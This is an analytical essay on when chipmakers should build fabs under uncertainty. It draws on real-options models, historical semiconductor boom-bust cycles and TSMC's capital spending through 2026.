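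After a slump, the firm adds nothing until demand passes its previous peak. Construction would therefore come in bursts even if the firm could add capacity in tiny steps. Fabs come in large units, which makes the bursts bigger. Pindyck's survey reports that a firm choosing the size of a single plant should build later but larger when uncertainty is greater.

In this model, a high share price is a poor guide to future construction because more uncertainty can raise the firm's market value while reducing how much it builds. At 20% volatility, about two-thirds of that value comes from the firm's options to expand and the rest from its existing capacity.

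### Tests of the theory

In *Option-based Capacity Planning for Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Yi-Yu Liang and Yon-Chun Chou of National Taiwan University applied this approach to a large chipmaker's output from 1994 to 2002 and estimated average growth of 26% a year and volatility of 33%. If a fab's value were as volatile as that company's output, the threshold would be about 3.1 at interest and payout rates of 4%. That figure is only a rough guide, because high fixed costs make profits swing more than output, while one bad year changes the value of a long-lived fab much less than it changes that year's sales.

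Liang and Chou then calculated what the company would have built if it had compared each addition with the value of making it one period later. The company would have spent less on capacity and earned between 0.1% and 7.6% more operating income. The test favors this rule because they estimated growth and volatility from the same years they used to judge it.

Evidence from outside the chip industry supports the prediction that uncertainty reduces investment. In *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment*, Leahy and Whited found this effect in a panel of US manufacturers, consistent with the theory of irreversible investment. In *Investment under Uncertainty*, List and Haigh (2010) found that students and professional traders making investment decisions in an experiment behaved broadly as the options model predicts, including its bad news principle. Neither result shows that firms wait until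 a project is worth two or three times its cost. In 1990, Pindyck called the gap between theory and evidence "disturbing" and said it was unclear how large the effects of uncertainty should be.

### Where the model fits a fab badly

In these models the firm can build instantly and has no rivals. A real fab takes years to build, so a chipmaker that waits for good news may miss much of the boom, and a competitor may win its customers in the meantime.

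The models also treat a project as a single payment, but chipmakers commit in stages, and the tools, which cost the most, come last. A company can construct the building first and decide on the tools when it knows more, much as TSMC left the choice of node at Kumamoto open. This lets a chipmaker start early and still keep most of the benefit of waiting. An announcement of a new fab is therefore weaker evidence of future supply than an order for tools.

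The assumption that technology stands still also fits chipmaking poorly. Waiting uses up the few years in which a node earns its best prices, so the threshold for a leading-edge fab could be closer to McDonald and Siegel's figures for shrinking projects than to 2 or 3.7. That supports the view that chip supply is fairly flexible. But a chipmaker that waits may be able to build for a better node. Bernanke gives the similar example of a firm that can buy the current computer system or wait for a better, cheaper one.

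New technology can also make the investment less irreversible. If a chipmaker can convert its tools to a newer node, as TSMC is doing with N5, a fab that loses its original customers may still have a use. In the two-outcome example, the advantage of waiting halves if the bad outcome is $16 billion instead of $8 billion. Conversion helps if customers move from one node to another, but it does little if demand for AI chips falls at every node.

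## How construction delays and rivals change the decision to wait

The basic model of waiting leaves out construction delays and rivals. Competition from rivals generally weakens the case for waiting. The effect of construction delays is harder to judge, because the two best-known models of it give opposite results.

### Two models of delay

*Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions* (Majd and Pindyck, 1985; published in a journal in 1987) models a factory that costs $6 million, built by a firm that can spend at most $1 million a year. Construction therefore takes at least six years, and the factory earns nothing until it is complete. The firm can stop at any point and resume later at no cost, but it never recovers what it has spent. The interest rate is 2%, the payout rate 6% and the volatility 20%.

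If the firm could build instantly, it would start once a finished factory was worth $8.6 million. With the six-year construction delay, it waits until a finished factory is worth $11.02 million, about twice the present value of the spending ($5.65 million). At 40% volatility, that threshold rises to $24.53 million.

The delay makes the factory a worse investment, but it does not make the firm more cautious about an investment of a given value. The $11.02 million trigger is the value of a factory that is already running, and this firm will miss six years of profit before its factory starts. Subtracting that lost profit gives a trigger of $7.69 million, which is 1.36 times the present value of the spending, compared with 1.43 times for a factory built instantly.

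By contrast, Bar-Ilan and Strange reported in *Investment Lags* (1996) that with a long construction lag, more uncertainty could lead a firm to invest sooner, even sooner than it would with no uncertainty. In their model, the firm commits to a plant, waits a fixed number of years and pays for it on completion. It cannot cancel during construction, but it can close the plant afterwards if the output price is too low to justify running it.

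Their reasoning holds up better than their numerical results. Sødal (2001), in *Entry, Exit and Scrapping Decisions with Investment Lags*, found that they had confused yearly volatility with the spread of prices over the whole lag, which affected every result. The table gives his corrected prices at which the firm commits to a plant. The plant costs 1 to build and 1 a year to run, and the discount rate is 2.5%.

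| Volatility | Entry price, no lag | Entry price, six-year lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.025 | 1.025 |
| 10% | 1.243 | 1.146 |
| 20% | 1.405 | 1.145 |
| 32% | 1.586 | 1.112 |
| 71% | 2.221 | 1.031 |

The lag removes most of the effect of uncertainty. The entry price drifts down once volatility passes about 14%, but it stays above 1.025, the price at which the firm would invest under certainty. Bar-Ilan and Strange had reported a minimum entry price of 0.960 at a volatility of about 13%. Sødal calculates that the lag would have to exceed 12 years to push the entry price below 1.025 at that volatility. Al-Foraih, Johnson and Duck (2014) solved the model by a different numerical method in *Investment Lags* and got almost the same values as Sødal.

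### Which assumptions fit a fab

The firm in Bar-Ilan and Strange's model gains from uncertainty because it can close the plant. Greater volatility makes both collapses and surges in price more extreme, but if the price collapses during construction, the firm can limit its loss by closing the plant and avoiding its running costs. If the price soars, the firm has a plant ready, while one that waited would be six years behind.

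This works only if running costs are large compared with the cost of the plant. In Sødal's table, the plant costs the same as running it for one year. At the chipmaker that Liang and Chou studied, the capacity to make one wafer a quarter cost about $9,514, and all other costs came to $659 per wafer. Capacity therefore cost the same as running it for 3.6 years, so closing a fab would have saved a much smaller share of the total cost than in Sødal's table. Sødal notes that a higher plant cost lengthens the lag needed to produce early investment. If a plant had no running costs, the firm would never close it. In a market without growth, a lag would then leave the entry price unchanged, and uncertainty would delay investment as much as in the basic model.

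Majd and Pindyck's assumption that a firm can pause at no cost fits the early part of a fab project quite well, since an empty building can stand for a year without much harm. It fits badly once the chipmaker has received its tools, because by then most of the money is spent and the tools age whether or not they are used.

In both models, a shortage costs the firm only the profit it misses. *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* (Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello, 2000) adds a further cost. It models an electric utility that has to meet demand, which grows by 350 megawatts a year on average. New capacity costs $1,000 per kilowatt plus $100 million per project. Each kilowatt of shortage costs the utility $250 a year, and each idle kilowatt costs it $100.

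When a plant takes one year to build, raising the standard deviation of demand from 10 to 450 megawatts delays the next plant by about a year, because the utility can soon fix a shortage and worries mainly about surplus. When a plant takes eight years, the same increase brings the next plant slightly forward, because the utility has to worry about shortages too.

With a discount rate of zero, they prove that uncertainty has no effect on the investment plan once construction takes longer than

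h* = √{2kq / [pg(p + q)]}

Here k is the fixed cost of a project, g is the yearly growth of demand, and p and q are the yearly costs of a unit of shortage and a unit of idle capacity. With the figures above, h* is 0.81 years. If a kilowatt of shortage costs only $10 a year, h* is 7.2 years. The two to three years it takes to build a fab could therefore be longer or shorter than h*, depending on what a shortage costs the owner.

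A foundry has no duty to meet demand, and a shortage lets it charge more. The shortage hurts it only if customers take their future business elsewhere, which is hard to do without a good alternative. A foundry with no close rival therefore resembles the utility with the $10 penalty, and uncertainty should still make it hesitate to build, while a foundry in a contested market is closer to the utility with the $250 penalty.

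Bar-Ilan and colleagues also prove that the firm should base each decision on its committed capacity, meaning everything it has built or is building. A foundry with several fabs under construction may therefore have good reason not to start another, even if customers are short of chips today.

Other work suggests that the outcome depends on the length of the lag, the growth rate and the degree of irreversibility. Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, finds that uncertainty reduces investment if the lag is short, while with a long lag investment first rises with uncertainty and then falls. Sarkar and Zhang (2013), in *Implementation lag and the investment decision*, find that longer lags and greater uncertainty normally raise the investment trigger, but can lower it if the project is reversible enough or grows fast enough. Fabs are about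 as irreversible as investments get, which makes this exception less likely to apply to them, but demand for AI chips has grown very fast, which makes it more likely.

### Building the shell before buying the tools

A chipmaker can put up a fab's building, or shell, before it commits to the tools, which gives it the option of opening the fab sooner.

Consider again the $20 billion fab that will be worth either $40 billion or $8 billion in a year, with equal odds and a 10% discount rate. Suppose $4 billion of the cost is for a shell that takes a year to build, and $16 billion is for tools that the owner can install at once when the shell is ready. Suppose also that opening a year late in a boom would cost the owner $10 billion of the $40 billion.

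| Plan | Value today ($ billions) |
|---|---|
| Commit to shell and tools now | 3.3 |
| Wait a year, then start if demand is strong | 5.2 |
| Build the shell now, buy tools only if demand is strong | 6.9 |

In the bad case, the third plan leaves the owner with an empty building and a loss of $4 billion instead of $12 billion. In the good case, the owner profits from the whole boom. Waiting is better only if a year's delay costs less than about $6.3 billion.

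In Majd and Pindyck's model, a firm becomes more committed to finishing a factory as it spends more on it. The firm starts only if the finished factory would be worth at least $11.02 million, but it continues if that value is at least $5.21 million when $3 million of spending remains, or $1.82 million when $1 million remains. A firm that started at the $11.02 million threshold would therefore continue at the halfway point even if the factory had lost half its value. Tools make up most of a fab's cost, so a chipmaker with an empty shell has yet to commit most of the money, while one that has installed half its tools will nearly always finish.

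A shell also lets a chipmaker finish a factory faster, which is worth more when demand is strong. In Majd and Pindyck's example, doubling the maximum rate of spending from $0.5 million to $1 million a year raises the project's value by about $1 million if a finished factory is worth $10 million, and by about $2.8 million if it is worth $15 million.

Some early spending also reveals a project's value, in which case more uncertainty can increase investment. Crouzet and Eberly give the example of a drug company that can learn whether a drug works only by running trials. Similarly, a chipmaker has to run wafers on a new process node to learn how many chips will work. But it does not need to build a fab to learn whether demand for AI will last.

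### What a rival does to the value of waiting

Waiting is less attractive if a rival can take the opportunity. *Strategic investment under uncertainty* (Chevalier-Roignant, Flath and colleagues, 2010) describes a two-firm model in which the first firm to build earns monopoly profits until the second builds, and then they share the market.

For the $20 billion fab from the earlier growth table, with 20% volatility, 6% growth and a 4% payout rate, a monopolist following the NPV rule would build once the fab could earn $0.8 billion a year. One that counts the value of waiting would build only once it could earn $1.6 billion a year. If a second firm has the same opportunity, and the two split the profit equally once both have built, the second firm builds when total profit reaches $3.2 billion a year, because its half is then $1.6 billion.

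Knowing this, each firm prefers building first to building second once total profit passes about $1.07 billion. Each then wants to start just before the other, so one of them builds at about that point. Its fab is worth $22.2 billion after allowing for the later competition, or 1.1 times its cost. The monopolist would have waited until its fab was worth twice its cost.

The effect depends on how likely the rival is to invest. Chevalier-Roignant and colleagues also describe a model by Lambrecht and Perraudin in which the winner takes the whole market and neither firm knows the other's costs. The investment threshold becomes (β + h)/(β − 1 + h), where h is the percentage chance that the rival invests when demand rises 1% to a new high. The thresholds below use β = 2, as in this example.

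| Chance that the rival moves when demand rises 1% | Investment threshold |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 |
| 1% | 1.5 |
| 4% | 1.2 |
| 9% | 1.1 |

A near-monopolist can wait for better information because its customers will still be there. It also has less reason to build, since any new fab lowers the price it gets for the output of its existing ones. A challenger has no existing output whose price it needs to protect. In a contested market, a chipmaker may have to build on much weaker evidence that demand will last.

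Adding another rival can delay building. In a three-firm model by Bouis and colleagues, covered in the same survey, the first firm builds later than it would with one rival, though still earlier than a monopolist would. A third competitor gives the second firm a reason to delay or hurry, which changes how long the first can expect to have the market to itself. In this model, more intense competition from the third firm makes the second build sooner, so the first gains less from building first.

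Steven Grenadier's *Option Exercise Games* (2002) models any number of identical firms expanding their capacity. As the number of firms rises, the option to wait loses most of its value, and firms invest at a net present value close to zero. However, Sødal cites a 1993 result by Leahy that competitive firms generally invest at the same price as a firm that ignores its rivals. Rivals' future plants hold down prices in a boom, so a new plant is worth less at any given price. This offsets the lower value of waiting. Even in a competitive chip industry, prices would therefore have to rise well above cost before firms expanded.

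Competition can also lead firms to build at the same time. In a 1996 model by Grenadier, two property owners can each redevelop a building, with a delay before the new one earns rent. Both may hold back while the market is strong, then start building when it weakens because each fears being left behind. This could explain why developers sometimes build while demand is falling. In his 1999 model, firms learn from one another's decisions, so one firm's investment can lead others to ignore their own information and follow. Firms that already sell in a market may instead tacitly hold back together, and volatile profits make this more likely, according to work by Huisman and Kort that Chevalier-Roignant and colleagues summarize.

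### Building early to keep a rival out

An incumbent may build ahead of demand to discourage a challenger from entering. The extra capacity lowers the price the challenger can expect for its chips, so the challenger needs stronger demand before it enters. The challenger has reason to believe the capacity will stay in use, because the incumbent cannot resell the fab and will keep running it at almost any price that covers materials and labor.

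Chronopoulos, Hagspiel and Fleten (2015), in *Stepwise Investment and Capacity Sizing under Uncertainty*, cite a two-firm model by Huisman and Kort in which the leader chooses its capacity partly to delay the follower's entry, though it cannot keep the follower out permanently. This strategy costs more when demand is uncertain, because a slump would leave the incumbent with idle fabs. A foundry whose rivals cannot match its yields has little reason to build extra capacity to delay them.

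### One large fab or several small ones

When a firm can choose a project's size as well as its timing, uncertainty affects both. In the utility model with a one-year lag, greater uncertainty delays each plant but raises its size from about 920 to 1,270 megawatts. With an eight-year lag, the size hardly changes.

A firm can also split a project into steps, which costs more in total but allows it to stop partway. Chronopoulos and colleagues find that if the size of each step is fixed, high uncertainty favors building everything at once, because the firm is reluctant to pay the extra cost of moving from one step to the next. If the firm can choose the sizes, they find that building in steps is always better and leads to more total capacity. Chipmakers are closer to the second case because they can fill a large cleanroom with tools gradually, although a minimum efficient set of tools limits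 how small a step can be.

Hagspiel, Huisman and Kort (2009), in *Production Flexibility and Investment under Uncertainty*, find that a firm that can cut output after construction invests earlier than one that has to run at a fixed rate, and that the difference grows with uncertainty. The flexible firm may even leave part of a new plant idle at first. But the benefit comes from saving variable costs, and a fab has few of those.

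### Models fitted to chip manufacturing

Researchers have applied these ideas to fabs, though mostly to older and smaller ones than those that make AI chips. In *As good as it gets*, Benavides, Duley and Johnson (1999) compared six designs for fabs using 200-millimeter wafers, the size before today's 300-millimeter wafers. The designs included standard fabs starting 10,000 or 20,000 wafers a month, a "minifab" starting 5,000, and versions of the two larger fabs that the owner could deploy or expand in steps.

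One model treats demand as geometric Brownian motion and lets the owner choose when to build, which favors building later than the net present value (NPV) rule would. Liang and Chou, who drew on this work, report that building modular plants one after another best balanced economies of scale and flexibility.

Liang and Chou's model, which produced lower capacity spending and slightly higher operating income, includes the lead time for new capacity. They ran it once assuming the company knew only the general behavior of demand, and once assuming it also knew demand one period ahead. In both cases, the modeled company built less than the real one had. Liang and Chou also found that capital cost per unit of capacity stayed fairly constant while the company's fixed assets grew tenfold, so a chipmaker that is already large may lose little by expanding in smaller steps.

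Neither study deals with the short life of a chip generation. *The Innovator's Dilemma revisited*, by Lukas and Kupfer, assumes that sales of a product grow by 8% a year until a new technology replaces it, then shrink by 8% a year. The replacement has a 20% chance of arriving each year, so the growth phase lasts five years on average. Prices fall by 2% a year, volatility is 20% and the discount rate is 10%. A firm that invests during the growth phase builds enough capacity to capture 30% of the product's potential cash flow. If it invests only after the decline begins, it builds half as much and requires a higher current cash flow before investing.

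A greater threat of replacement leads the firm to build less and later. This is consistent with McDonald and Siegel's finding that the threshold is low for projects that lose value quickly, because their threshold is the value a project must reach, measured as a multiple of its cost. A dollar of current profit adds less to that value when the profit will not last, so a chipmaker might accept a smaller margin over cost on a short-lived node and still need higher profits today before it builds.

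Uncertainty about construction time can slightly favor an earlier start. At a 10% discount rate, a fab that will be worth $40 billion when it opens in exactly three years is worth $30.1 billion today. If it is equally likely to open in two years or four, it is worth $30.2 billion, because discounting makes the gain from opening early a little larger than the loss from opening late. The effect is tiny, and a fab that opens too late for its main customer's product launch could easily lose more than this gain.

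### What to expect from one dominant foundry

Most of these models imply the same order of spending for a foundry with no close rival and fast-growing but uncertain demand. It should secure land and shells early, then delay buying tools for as long as it can without missing the boom. Once the tools are installed, it should nearly always finish the project. Even when its fabs are full, it should build later, and probably less, than a foundry whose customers could easily leave. A credible competitor would probably make it build sooner, even without winning many orders.

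The models differ on how the foundry should respond if AI demand becomes more uncertain. The high cost of tools, the low cost of running them and a lag of only two to three years suggest it should wait longer. Rapid growth and the risk of driving customers to a competitor suggest it should wait less. Which factors matter more depends largely on how much future business the foundry would lose by leaving customers short of chips, which is much harder to estimate than the price of a fab.

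## What past chip capacity cycles show

In every boom since the 1960s, chipmakers have had to decide whether to build factories or wait. TechInsights' *Cyclical History of the Semiconductor Industry* counts 14 downturns since the market for integrated circuits emerged in 1963, or one every 4.4 years. On average, chip sales fell 8% and equipment sales fell 20%, but the worst downturns were far deeper.

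### How a shortage becomes a glut

A cycle usually starts with a shortage. Prices rise, and chipmakers use their high profits to order new capacity. None of them knows how much the others will add, and the new fabs open at about the same time, two or three years later. Supply then exceeds demand, prices collapse, and chipmakers cut spending until demand catches up and the next shortage begins. Cadence's *Is the latest DRAM bobsled run already coming to an end?* (2010) reports that the memory analyst Jim Cantore also blamed the time it takes to build and equip fabs.

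In the cobweb model, the simplest account of such a market, producers base next year's output on this year's price. Suppose the price of a chip is 200 − Q, where Q is output, and next year's output is 20 plus 0.8 times this year's price. The market balances when output and price are both 100. If output starts at 80, the price is 120, so next year's output is 116 and the price drops to 84. Output then falls to 87 and the price rises to 113. Each swing is a fifth smaller than the last. If next year's output were instead −20 plus 1.2 times this year's price, each swing would be a fifth larger than the last.

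Kerekes (2016), in *a simple guide to semiconductor memory boom-bust cycles*, compares the memory market of the 1980s to the "hog cycle", the standard example of a cobweb model. Unlike a farmer, who can breed fewer pigs after a bad year, a chipmaker cannot undo its investment in a fab. In the example, output would stay near 116 instead of falling to 87. If demand grew by 10% a year, the surplus would last about a year and a half, and the owners would keep their fabs running during that time.

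The model leaves out demand shocks, which matter a great deal. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* finds that overspending before a downturn correlates poorly with how bad the downturn is, although many people in the industry believe that overspending determines the severity.

### Orders that disappear

Customers make chip shortages look worse than they are. In Tom's Hardware's *A deeper look at the tightened chipmaking supply chain*, the Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon explains that when delivery times lengthen, buyers hoard chips and place the same order with several suppliers. This inflates apparent demand until deliveries speed up and buyers start cancelling orders. He says chip executives have "precisely zero" visibility into actual demand.

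Orders can grow quickly during a shortage. For example, if customers need 100 chips but the supplier can make only 80, it may give each customer 80% of its order. To get the full amount, customers raise their orders to 125. The supplier can now fill only 64% of each order, so customers raise their orders again, to 156. The supplier would have to nearly double its capacity to fill these orders, even though real demand has not changed.

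Around 2000, customers of Cisco, which makes networking equipment, grew tired of waiting and placed duplicate orders with several distributors. According to MHL News, Cisco stockpiled components and helped its manufacturers buy more parts, and then its backlog disappeared as customers canceled the duplicates. Goncalves (2002), in *When Do Minor Shortages Inflate to Great Bubbles?*, puts Cisco's inventory write-offs at over $2.5 billion. He also says that Intel, short of Pentium III processors in November 1999, planned a new plant for early 2000. Later that year, Intel blamed a revenue shortfall partly on large customers canceling their orders.

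Chipmakers treat their own suppliers in much the same way. *An Empirical Analysis of Forecast Sharing in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain* (Terwiesch, Ren and colleagues, 2004) measures "forecast inflation", the share of forecast tool orders that the buyer never places. Toolmakers protect themselves by starting work late. *Measuring Imputed Cost in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain* (Cohen, Ho and colleagues) estimates that one supplier behaved as if a cancellation cost it about twice as much as a delay. Exaggerated forecasts can therefore slow the delivery of tools that a chipmaker actually needs.

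Long relationships between buyers and suppliers help keep forecasts honest. *Sharing forecast information in a supply chain* (2003) shows that buyers have an incentive to inflate their forecasts, but that honest forecasting can last if suppliers can detect exaggeration and punish it later. It is less likely to last in an unstable industry like AI chips.

### The memory race of 2006 to 2009

The closest episode to the cobweb model was in DRAM, the working memory in computers. Lee (2015), in *The Chicken Game and the Amplified Semiconductor Cycle*, traces it to a shortage in 2006. PC makers had underestimated their sales, and Samsung had converted some DRAM lines to flash memory after DRAM prices plunged in 2005. By the end of 2006, the Taiwanese producer Powerchip had an operating margin of 43%.

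Before Microsoft released Windows Vista, analysts expected it to at least double the memory in each PC. Taiwan's financial sector lent local DRAM makers about $25 billion. Powerchip and its Japanese partner Elpida planned four new fabs, and Germany's Qimonda decided to build one in Singapore. These companies were relying on a forecast of PC demand, and nobody had promised to buy the memory they would make.

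Many consumers and companies put off buying Windows Vista. By April 2007, DRAM prices had fallen close to the cash cost of production, yet most producers kept to their investment plans. Each hoped to lower its costs by growing and by moving to finer circuits, which fit more chips on a wafer. Moving from 70 to 60 nanometers, for example, raised output per wafer by about 30%, so these efforts to cut costs added to the glut. Samsung could have switched lines to flash again, but it raised its DRAM output by 31% in a year to defend its market share.

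The first big cutbacks came in September 2008, about 17 months after prices had neared cash cost. The financial crisis then sharply reduced demand, and the price of a common DRAM chip fell 75%, from a high of $2.29 that year to $0.58. In March 2009, Samsung was still using 89% of its capacity, but Powerchip was using 23% and its Taiwanese rival ProMOS 15%. The ten producers in Lee's table averaged about 67%, weighted by capacity. ProMOS's rate was so low partly because its partner Hynix, which needed to fill its own fabs, had stopped buying from it.

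Qimonda declared bankruptcy in January 2009, and Elpida followed in 2012 with $5.6 billion in debt. Most producers had been losing money since the second quarter of 2007, so overbuilding had done serious damage before the financial crisis began and made the slump much worse.

### Three slumps at TSMC

TSMC's slumps were quicker, and they look more like collapses in demand than the result of a building race.

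| Last full quarter | Low point | Time to low point | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 1998 (102% utilization) | Q3 1998 (58%) | Two quarters | 102% in Q2 1999 |
| Q4 2000 (105%) | Q3 2001 (41%) | Three quarters | 85% in Q2 2002 |
| Q3 2008 (close to 100%) | Q1 2009 (below 40%) | Two quarters | Near or above 100% in early 2010 |

The figures up to 2001 come from TSMC's *2001 4th Quarter Results* (2002).

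Each fall took less time than it takes to build a fab. A chipmaker that began building a fab in the last full quarter before a slump would have opened it after the low point. In the first and third cases, existing fabs were probably full again by then.

In 2001 the world chip market shrank by about 30%. Semiconductor Digest reported that TSMC shipped 53% fewer wafers in the third quarter than a year earlier. Over the full year, TSMC's revenue fell by 24% while its cost of goods sold fell by less than 1%, and its operating profit fell by 71%. TSMC's costs were about as inflexible as those of the hypothetical foundry described earlier.

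TSMC responded by cutting investment. Its capex in the fourth quarter of 2001 was 64% lower than a year before, and it planned a further 25% cut for 2002. In July 2002 it lowered that year's forecast again (Wang 2002, *TSMC*), even though utilization had recovered to 85% (StatementDog transcript of the second-quarter 2002 call).

The slump was much milder for the newest technology. In January 2002 TSMC expected to use about 60% of its total capacity that quarter but 90% of its leading-edge capacity. A speaker at a National Academies meeting said that leading-edge plants almost always run full, even when overall utilization is falling. This pattern favors owners of N3 and N2 fabs, but it has not held for memory. DRAM makers' 12-inch fabs, the most modern type at the time, were among those idle in 2009.

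The 2008 slump also shows how a modest fall in consumer demand can become a large fall in foundry shipments. Rick Tsai, then TSMC's chief executive, gave US figures for the fourth quarter of 2008 on the company's first-quarter 2009 investor call (transcribed in StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2009 Q1 法說會逐字稿*). Consumers bought 8% less electronics than a year earlier. Manufacturers shipped 10% less, chip companies 20% less and foundries 30–40% less, because companies at each stage were also running down their stocks. Orders recovered quickly once those stocks ran low. TSMC's wafer shipments rose from 0.9 million in the first quarter of 2009 to 2.45 million in the third, almost entirely from fabs it already had.

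### Raising spending after the crisis

TSMC badly underestimated the recovery. Early in 2009, it expected the world chip market to shrink by 30% that year. It changed the forecast to 20% in April (Liu 2009, *TSMC Expects Lower Market Decline Than Previously Thought*) and to 12% in October. The market shrank by about 9%.

The company's founder, Morris Chang, returned as chief executive in June 2009, and TSMC soon began to spend more.

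| Year | TSMC's plan | What it spent |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | | $1.89 billion |
| 2009 | $1.5 billion (April), then $2.7 billion (October) | $2.67 billion |
| 2010 | $4.8 billion | $5.94 billion |
| 2011 | $7.8 billion | |

The Taipei Times (2011) reported the last two of these figures. TSMC planned to spend more than four times as much in 2011 as it had in 2008.

The extra money in 2009 did not increase that year's capacity. In April, TSMC expected its total capacity to grow by 6% in 2009 and its advanced capacity by 11%. In October, after nearly doubling the budget, it gave the same figures. On that month's earnings call, Chang said that TSMC's advanced lines had been full for two quarters and would stay full "as far as the eyes can see".

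New capacity soon followed, however. TSMC expected its 12-inch capacity to grow by 8% in the first quarter of 2010 alone. It could expand this quickly because it had kept building the latest phase of its Fab 12 throughout the slump. The clean rooms were ready by April 2009, and the first production tools were due around the middle of the year. TSMC had thus done roughly what models of staged investment recommend, finishing the shell during the slump and buying the tools once demand was clear. But the rush led to problems in matching the new tools to one another. These problems cut TSMC's gross margin by about 1.5 percentage points in one quarter, and the company expected them to cut it by about 2 points in the next.

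Chang's reasons for spending so much differed by technology. On TSMC's January 2010 earnings call, he admitted a slight risk of building too much capacity for older nodes, where TSMC had real competitors, but he thought losing market share and customers' trust was a greater danger. For the newest nodes, he expected TSMC to be by far the leading supplier for at least two years and saw almost no risk of overcapacity.

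Most of the money went to those newest nodes. The theory of rivalry alone would not predict this, because it implies that a foundry with no close competitor can wait. But a lack of competitors also makes a price collapse less likely, which is a reason to build sooner under the bad news principle. TSMC also had firmer evidence of demand than the DRAM makers in 2006, since its lines were already full and it had checked customers' forecasts against its own market research. A year later Chang was still forecasting more demand than TSMC could meet.

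### Memory and foundry booms since 2010

The DRAM shakeout left three large producers, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. Lee argued in 2015 that they could now restrain their expansion, that new companies could no longer afford to enter, and that the old cycle would fade. DRAM prices had been stable since 2013.

Memory chip sales boomed in 2017 and 2018, then slumped in 2019. Near the top of that boom, New Electronics' *Semi sales set to surpass $400bn in 2018* drew a trend line of 15% annual growth through the industry's long history of booms and busts. But its own figures put 2018 sales at four times their 1994 level, which implies growth of only about 6% a year.

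Concentration among memory makers may have prevented another race like that of 2007, but they still went through a slump after the pandemic. They cut capital spending below what they needed to maintain existing capacity, according to SemiWiki. There were signs that capacity had been shrinking since the third quarter of 2022, so memory makers had less of it when orders for HBM took off.

Foundry customers made much firmer commitments in the pandemic boom than in earlier ones. *TSMC Throws Down a $40B-$44B Gauntlet, Far Surpassing Intel And Samsung* (Patel, 2022) reports that customers paid TSMC $6.7 billion in advance over six months for capacity beyond its existing plans. Nvidia's supply obligations to all its suppliers rose from $2.57 billion to $6.9 billion in a year. TSMC said it based its planning on an "industry megatrend" of 5G phones and high-performance computing. Sales of phones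 and PCs then fell, and TSMC held its spending below the peak until 2025. The advance payments gave TSMC some protection on the capacity they covered, but they could not sustain consumer demand.

### Base rates for a forecaster

TSMC's capacity has grown by about 10% a year over the long run. It could make 4.4 million 8-inch wafers in 2001 and 9.95 million in 2009. In 2021 it shipped 14.1 million 12-inch wafers, equal to about 32 million 8-inch wafers by area. Shipments grew by only about 6% a year from 2016 to 2021. The 20% capacity increase that TSMC planned for 2011 was about twice its long-run rate.

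Advanced capacity can grow faster than the total, partly because TSMC converts older lines. TSMC's 12-inch capacity grew 8% in early 2010, a pace that would come to 36% over a full year. Epoch AI estimates that N3 and N5 output rose by about half in 2025, but some of that increase came from filling existing fabs. Growth of 20–30% a year in advanced wafer capacity, sustained for several years, would be strong by historical standards. A forecast much above that would need evidence of fabs already under construction.

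TSMC's quarterly capex fell by about two-thirds in past slumps. It dropped 64% between the end of 2000 and the end of 2001, and in the first quarter of 2009 it was 65% below the 2008 quarterly average. TSMC initially planned much smaller annual cuts, of 25% for 2002 and 21% for 2009, but it ended up spending 41% more in 2009 than in 2008. Its annual capex plan is therefore a weak guide to actual spending, particularly in the year after a slump.

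Delays to new process nodes have been fairly short at TSMC. Patel notes that N3, which arrived about two and a half years after the previous major node, was the company's first since 28-nanometer to take more than two years. Fab cancellations are harder to count because a company can postpone a project for years without formally canceling it. The risk seems to depend heavily on who is building. TSMC kept preparing Fab 12 in 2001, when less than half of its capacity was in use, and again in early 2009. Qimonda went bankrupt less than two years after deciding to build in Singapore. An announcement from a profitable market leader therefore deserves much more weight than one from an indebted challenger.

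If downturns began at random, on average once every 4.4 years, the chance of at least one between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030 would be about 60%. Most would be mild, but a forecast in which chipmakers raise their spending every year to 2030 still assumes an unusually long run without an interruption.

### Whether AI breaks the pattern

Some analysts think these base rates no longer apply. Ben Bajarin of Creative Strategies told Tom's Hardware that AI has produced a "gigacycle" and expects supply to remain tight as long as companies are building AI infrastructure. On this view, the demand comes from a lasting change in how people use computers.

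According to Silicon Valley Watcher's *The chip industry's boom and bust cycles*, industry leaders announce every four years or so that the cycle is over, and they have been wrong each time. But they were often right about the technology. Participants at a National Academies meeting traced earlier surges in chip demand to the PC, the internet and wireless communications, all of which lasted. TSMC's utilization still fell to 41% in 2001, a few years into the internet's growth. Even if AI transforms the economy, chipmakers could have idle fabs for a year or two if buyers order too early or pause to use the chips they have.

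Optimistic forecasts for leading-edge chips have a better record. In 2010 Chang predicted that TSMC would not overbuild its newest nodes, and a year later that had held up. TSMC had also avoided the 2009 price collapse that ruined DRAM makers. Chang attributed the difference to memory being a commodity, so that a glut hurts every producer, while a foundry makes custom chips that a customer cannot easily buy elsewhere. AI accelerators are custom chips in this sense. The HBM beside them is closer to a commodity, although producers have to qualify it for each customer.

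Having fewer producers should also make a race to build fabs less likely, since TSMC has no rival of the kind Samsung faced in 2007. But this gives little support to forecasts of abundant chips. Lee found that the three surviving DRAM makers stabilized prices and raised profits by holding back capacity. If concentration has also made the cycle in advanced chips milder, it has probably done so by making the booms smaller, and fewer new fabs would then be built to supply AI companies than past booms suggest.

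## TSMC's investment decisions, 2021 to 2026

In 2021, during the pandemic chip shortage, TSMC planned to spend $100 billion over three years, as a Goldman Sachs analyst recalled on the company's January 2026 call. Stratechery attributes the increase in spending to the shortage and to a belief in 5G. TSMC's spending fell after ChatGPT was released in late 2022.

| Year | Capex | Change |
|---|---|---|
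| 2021 and 2022 | About $66 billion in total | |
| 2023 | About $30 billion | Down |
| 2024 | $29.8 billion | Slightly down |
| 2025 | $40.9 billion | +37% |
| 2026 (plan) | $60–64 billion | +47% to +56% |
| 2027 (analysts' estimates) | $75–90 billion | +21% to +45% |

The figures for 2021 to 2023 follow from the totals TSMC gave in January 2026 of $167 billion for the last five years and $101 billion for the last three. For 2027, 张 reports estimates of $85 billion from Goldman Sachs and $90 billion from UBS, and an average of $75 billion from a Bloomberg survey. All three predate the sharp fall in AI shares in November.

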